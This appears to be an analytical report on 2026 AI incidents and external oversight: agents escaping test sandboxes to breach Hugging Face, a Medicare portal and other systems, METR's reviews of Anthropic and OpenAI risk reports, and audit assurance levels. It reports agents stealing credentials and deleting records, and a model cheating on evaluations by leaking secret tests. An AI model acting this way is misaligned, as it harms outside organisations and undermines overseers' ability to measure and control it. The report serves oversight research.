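| Changed afterwards | OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and added monitoring | Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review | Anthropic added live monitoring and rules for outside testers | Anthropic cut live internet access for internal evaluations |

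### Measuring the response

Time to detect runs from the start of the unwanted activity until someone recognises it. The other three measures start at that moment. Time to contain ends when the activity stops, time to recover when systems are clean and back in normal use, and time to notify when the affected party is told.

| Organisation and incident | Detect | Contain | Recover | Notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
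| Hugging Face, its own breach | Within 2½ days of entry | Within the same 2½ days | Affected machines rebuilt by 16 July; end of credential replacement not given | Public told 3 days after the cut-off |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | 8 days after entry | 5½ hours to start stopping tests, 10 days to shut down the last copy of the model | Not given | About 1 day |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Not given | Not given | At least 29 days |
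| Anthropic, Irregular's environment | At least 6 months for the oldest incident | Same day | Outside tests resumed within 39 days | 3 days for the first three incidents |
| Anthropic, police tip | About 2 months, including notification | Not given | Not given | – |

OpenAI's figure of eight days counts from when agents entered Hugging Face. Counting from their return to the internet on 8 July gives eleven and a half days, and counting from their first internet access on 26 May gives 54. An internal team saw forbidden internet access at around that time, so one could also argue that OpenAI detected the problem almost at once, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped its significance even by early July. A useful report therefore gives separate times for the first alarm, for when someone understood it and for the decision to act. In this case, the alarm of 27 June came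 two weeks before the breach, and the decision was to let the test continue.

OpenAI needed five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. That would be a respectable response time against a human intruder, but agents work faster. Less than three hours after the alarm on 19 July, the agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI store. OpenAI is now building a system that ends a test automatically if the person on call doesn't answer within a short time, which seems a better remedy than asking people to respond faster.

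Recovery can also stall when the responders' tools fail. Hugging Face tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with language models, but the first commercial models it used blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises having such a model ready before an incident.

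In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its message 83 days after the breach, and the message went unread for another day and a half. Throughout that time, any other attacker could have used the flaw in the portal, and only OpenAI was in a position to warn the portal's owner.

A company can measure these times without waiting for a real incident. The vendor of the email assistant could have a harmless test agent try to send a dummy invoice to an outside address at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the staff. The vendor would then time the alarm, the decision to cut off outgoing mail and the call to the customer.

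Time to detect covers only incidents that someone has found, so a shorter time doesn't always mean better monitoring. When Anthropic discovered the January incident, its longest known detection time rose from about three months to more than six, even though its search had become more thorough.

### The test environment as a system to evaluate

Companies test models before release to find out what they can do, and for hacking tests they remove safeguards that customers' versions have. The test environment therefore has to contain a system that may be more dangerous than the product. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct internet access but shared a service that could fetch files from outside. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

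Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox that has no internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the test, a monitor should end any run that leaves the permitted scope. The prompt has to state that scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment, because a false claim can lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

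Testers should also check that every task has a solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and a persistent agent that cannot complete its task by permitted means is more likely to try others.

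All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments from the same supplier, Irregular. Both companies wrongly believed the environment was sealed. A general security audit of Irregular, of the kind NIST suggests for suppliers, could easily have missed this fault, and so could certification. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the test would probably have exposed it in minutes. Buyers of test environments need that kind of check, and the contract should specify who carries it out.

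Both developers argue that their current safeguards would have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both claims are plausible, but the developers already knew which behaviour to look for, which is also the weakness of scoring a filter on published attacks.

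The police tip shows that the next incident may not involve a sandbox escape. In August, Anthropic reported that it had searched recent internal evaluations for agents that had escaped their sandboxes, and had found no case of one breaking through to outside systems. But Haiku 4.5 already had live internet access, and its instructions forbade logging in and entering personal data but didn't cover submitting forms.

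### Sharing incidents and reporting them

When the companies shared information, they got results quickly. Anthropic found its first three incidents three days after OpenAI published, and OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on the day they compared credentials. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

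Public databases help people find cases, but their entries can be unreliable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, dates the Anthropic breaches to between April and July. The discovery of the January incident showed that this range was wrong.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer. Fortune also reported that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which agents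 took over a German wiki, but wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

Governments demanded more of AI companies in the autumn. Stan reports that after Anthropic briefed the White House on its October cases, officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. In Australia, the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, which the government may introduce in 2027.

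### How serious was the harm?

The companies have tended to stress that the damage was limited, and some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept access to the portal. Anthropic says its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". Fortune (2026) reported in July that even Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

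Some of the affected bodies objected most to the delay in disclosure. Philadelphia's police called the two months before they heard about the tip "unacceptable". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also describes the prime minister's criticism of the company's response. The direct damage in the Medicare and police cases seems to have been small, but neither body could assess it until someone told them about the incident.

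The Hugging Face breach was more serious. It compromised the confidentiality of four private code repositories, and the agents' lack of malice does not change that. OpenAI itself calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded in September that the models had behaved recklessly and had read the evidence in a biased way, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The July report mentioned credentials and access to several hundred rows of one company's data, and the September report added that Claude had deleted records. A severity rating from the first week of an investigation is best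 treated as provisional.

### Why published incidents cannot give a rate

The rate of incidents per run depends almost entirely on which runs one counts. Anthropic's first search found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the total was seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, but many of the extra transcripts came from settings where an agent had little opportunity to attack anyone.

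The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 give a far higher figure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard practice there at the time but no longer is. With so few runs, the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. Even a precise figure would apply only to a hacking exercise without the usual cyber safeguards, and would be of very little use for estimating how often Claude misbehaves in everyday tasks such as sorting mail.

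The number of incidents is just as uncertain as the number of runs. Companies can publish only the incidents they find, so one that searches harder will find more and look worse. Each company also sets its own threshold for what is serious enough to report. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the detailed reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are no evidence that Google or Meta had fewer. To compare developers, an evaluator would need to run the same tasks a known number of times on each one's models, apply the same definition of an incident, and search every transcript equally thoroughly.

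## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can search an AI company's transcripts only if the company allows it, so outside evaluation depends on agreements about what the evaluators may see, what they may publish and who pays. METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has worked under several such agreements. Since 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

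METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first of these reviews, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The evaluators read both the full and redacted drafts, so they knew what the public would not see. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

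### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). A model that could do researchers' work might speed up progress in dangerous fields, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. The first claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work.

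METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May. Besides the public documents, the evaluators had a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. They also drew on an earlier review of a different Anthropic report. For that review, the company had shown them five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions.

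The survey questions were the weakest part of the case. Sixteen employees had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have been the same whether they all put the chance at 40 per cent or at zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent.

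Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because it followed up only on answers that implied more risk, anyone who had mistakenly answered too low got no similar chance to correct it. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But employees were also told in the survey's opening line that their answers would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and were asked in one table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

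Anthropic had reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them never answered the question directly. METR's original review, which covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, treats this as a significant issue. Its updated version anticipates Anthropic's corrections and moves the complaint to an appendix. METR advises readers to use the original. That seems right, because the original shows more plainly which of the company's errors an outsider found.

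METR also objected to the logic of the argument. Evidence against full automation does not rule out an enormous speed-up in AI progress, which might happen if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic also had not argued explicitly that AI would automate AI research before other kinds of research, such as research relevant to weapons.

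### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, but rated itself "uncertain" on whether this was enough to show that the risk was low. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science.

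A buyer could take the same position on the email assistant. Suppose the vendor says that the assistant will never delete a client's mail and offers a poll of its own engineers as proof. The buyer thinks the poll is nearly worthless, but checks the assistant's login and finds that it has no permission to delete anything. The claim is true, though the vendor hasn't shown it. If next year's version gets that permission, the poll will be the buyer's only evidence.

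METR's reasons could stop applying in the same way. Only a model already on sale can have a record of months of public use, so such a record can't help a company decide whether to release a model. The May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic's risk report had to cover an unreleased "Model 2", which had no record of public use.

### The misalignment section

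The August report was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and its tests of the finished models. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

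Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3^4). If a single mistaken assumption could defeat them all, the chance of all four being wrong could be close to 30 per cent. A reviewer therefore has to examine what the arguments have in common as well as each argument separately.

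Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based their verdict partly on examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

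These judgments are compatible, because the first is about the models of July 2026 and the second about the method. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, that reason weakens with each more capable model. The company then needs a method that would reveal any increase in risk, and METR doubts that it has one.

A favourable review of one section is also no evidence about the others. METR's May review of the February report did not cover its sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for those weapons and revised one of its ratings for them.

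### How fast research was speeding up

METR's deepest look inside Anthropic concerned the pace of the company's research. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two also seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

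Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public wording gave a false impression of which side of the line the company was on. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

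The evaluators published a longer study on the same day as their review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

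They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

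| Analysis of the index | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The choice of method affects the result at least as much as statistical noise does. The low end, 1.1, means hardly any acceleration. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

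The index is only part of METR's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not be conclusive either.

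Access gave the evaluators information that outsiders could not have worked out. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results of released models alone, but not the results once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the evaluators changed their minds because of what they saw, which makes it less likely that they set out to find this result.

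### A result that depended on how to count cheating

METR had much less to work with at OpenAI. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had API access to the model, including a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied a guide to setting up its coding software. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

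The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
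|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure may make the figure too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and the resulting figure is well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

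METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable but not fully independent, because METR's own measurement had failed and it relied partly on OpenAI's evidence instead.

OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

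### What the agreements allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts of this kind. Assessors must submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and anything they produce with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is a broader ground for review than the one in METR's informal understanding, since a company can call any risk estimate it dislikes inaccurate. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result.

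A year later, OpenAI relaxed these terms for some assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A long delay could matter as much as a redaction if the assessment concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

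Anthropic had announced its own new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

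| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Right to publish | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's May review, Anthropic | Risk report, confidential supplement, answers to questions | Permitted, but Anthropic made none | Anthropic could veto | Not given |
| METR's June evaluation, OpenAI | Model through an API, its reasoning, questionnaire answers | OpenAI could block non-public information | OpenAI had to approve the text | Not given for METR; OpenAI offers assessors payment or credits |
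| METR's October review, Anthropic | Internal version of the risk report | Permitted, but Anthropic made none | Anthropic could veto | Not given |
| METR's November assessment, Anthropic | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | METR could share its main conclusions and disclose redactions | No payment, but free tokens |
| Anthropic's October terms for METR | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | No veto | Evaluators should not hold equity or depend on the company financially |
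| OpenAI's November terms, four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays | Not given |

The evaluators with the most access also had the most to leave out, so ranking the documents from fewest redactions to most would put them in almost the reverse order of access. For example, Anthropic made no redactions to the May and October reviews, in which METR had seen relatively little beyond written reports and answers.

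### Confidentiality and redaction

An evaluator who needs a company's approval might soften a finding without being asked. The published reviews show little sign of this, since METR called two of Anthropic's reports inadequate even though Anthropic could veto both reviews. Readers would normally have no way to know that a company had blocked a review. But Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that it was examining the report for the May review, so readers would have noticed a veto. A developer gives up very little by allowing this, and it makes the reviews that are published more credible.

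Redactions are harder to defend against. The argument for them is that details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would increase the danger METR is trying to assess. But redactions also prevent other researchers from checking METR's reasoning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of these risks is too young for anyone to talk of "auditing", since there are no settled methods and companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could prove wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would prefer companies to publish the evidence instead of asking the public to rely on opaque judgments.

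Cotra's argument is persuasive for a question like the pace of AI research, on which experts with the same data disagree. It is weaker for a question with a clear answer, such as whether an employee answered a survey question, because one trustworthy person who has seen the record is enough. For the redacted evidence on acceleration, Mowshowitz suggests a third option, that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators could then question METR's conclusions without Anthropic having to reveal the details to its competitors.

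### Few evaluators, working by invitation

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

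Staffing is a real problem, because one question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR is also one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and its website lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners too. These companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Even without payment, METR would therefore lose more than a single contract if it lost a developer's goodwill.

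More evaluators would help, but they would also need ways to check each other's results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a second team with the same access but a different rule on cheating could have published a figure 24 times as high as METR's standard estimate.

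Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR can publish its findings and disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its detailed terms. Anthropic's decision to give up the veto partly answers the complaint about independence but does not address the one about authority.

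Developers, by contrast, argue for keeping outside assessments limited. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three purposes. An assessor can confirm the developer's own work, test the same claim by other methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. METR's reviews of the risk reports mostly served the first purpose, and its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation served the second. The Forum argues that developers should choose the type and depth of assessment to fit the model and the risk. Repeating all of a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, may expose trade secrets, and will never reproduce the results exactly because the models' answers vary. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do this work well and that assessors have no common technical standards.

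These costs are a good reason not to repeat every test on every model. The Forum recommends light confirmation for models far from a danger threshold, but suggests that models near or beyond one might also need independent testing. METR thinks Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed such a threshold by July. By the Forum's reasoning, a review based only on the company's written report, like the one METR published in October, is therefore too light for them.

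## The White House accord and a scale for the strength of audits

METR negotiated its access to Anthropic and OpenAI separately with each company. On 29 September 2026, six US companies jointly promised to let outsiders check their safety controls by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though December's reports list xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

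### Four layers and two deadlines

The accord fills one page, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers, which the email assistant's vendor could copy. The first layer is internal controls, such as the injection filter and a monitor that watches outgoing mail. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone repairs them when they don't. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that managers fix the problems found.

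The signatories say the controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks during training and use, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. This last clause follows the summer's incidents at three of the companies.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

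This order is awkward because the auditors start a month before the standards they would audit against are due. The committees may also have little to review when they meet, since the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditor's job is slightly unclear too. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models directly.

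Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements and assigns no agency to enforce it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The case for the accord and the case against

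Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the accord would give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that he also presented it as a start that the whole industry could agree on. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The best argument for the accord is probably speed. Six competitors accepted the same four layers at once, despite disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, while a law might take years.

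*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord less favorably, as self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Even one signatory, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start". Experience in other industries gives some reason for worry. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed years in which the regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work, and Enron's accountants approved its books until shortly before it collapsed.

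The critics are right about enforcement. But a dated public promise is still easier to hold a company to than a general commitment to safety, because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. The answer will mean little unless people also know how thorough the audit is.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, eight months before the accord, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a scale for the strength of audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by an outside party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so an audit at a high level can still conclude that a company's security is terrible.

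| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem |
| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, full safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its rules where the auditor looked |
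| 3, high | Years | White-box access, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to its limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

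The lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers get. Because the auditor checks only a sample of records, some violations can go unnoticed. If a developer made 200 release decisions and skipped a compulsory test in four of them, an auditor who examines 20 decisions at random will miss all four about 65 per cent of the time. With a sample of 100, that falls to 6 per cent. But an employee who chooses which records to hand over can hide all four from the auditor in either case.

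At Level 4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the company, and its staff could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China might need it.

An audit can also be right about what it examined and wrong about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They give four ways this can happen:

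- The auditor examines the best-known product while the company's own staff use a riskier model. An audit of OpenAI's products on sale would have missed the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face.
- The developer changes a setting after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when software splits the job into many small steps.
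- The company protects its public API well but leaves the weights exposed on its training servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. A level 1 audit rules out very few of these errors. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

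Either level would satisfy the accord. A company could keep its promise with a three-week test of one product, and an auditor hired on 31 December would have time for little more before the board committees are due to meet. Companies can afford more thorough audits. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, and a $3 million audit would cost 0.01 per cent of that. Qualified people are much harder to find. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of advanced AI.

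Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's case for universal audits, but it hardly affects the usefulness of the scale.

### Why levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They called both dates uncertain.

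An auditor can check the records a company provides, but the hardest problem is that the auditor can't easily show that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature with one setting or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One partial remedy is compute accounting, which tracks what the company's chips were doing. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and can account for 97 per cent of their working time in a month. The missing time equals 3,000 chips running for 30 days, or 10,000 chips running for nine. An auditor who trusts the records can rule out a secret training run that needed more than the missing time, but not a smaller one. Researchers are working on ways to prove mathematically that a given training run produced a given model, so that auditors would not have to trust the records.

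Developers also change their systems much faster than auditors can write reports. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically after an important change, but there is no agreement on how large that change must be. For level 3, they suggest embedding auditors in the company as a simple form of continuous monitoring, along with software that detects changes.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, because the information that would convince an auditor is often what the company most wants to protect. Secure enclaves may help. An enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program to run the test. The hardware then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. After checking the fingerprint, the developer sends the key that unlocks the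 model's weights, and the evaluator sends the key that unlocks the test questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. Neither side sees the other's data, so the developer can't train its next model on the questions.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips with PySyft, a framework from the non-profit OpenMined. As of January, they had used it only with small models not in commercial service. An enclave suits a fixed set of questions better than a red-teamer who changes tactics after each reply. A score from an enclave doesn't show that customers get the same model, so an auditor would still need to compare the tested model with the one customers use.

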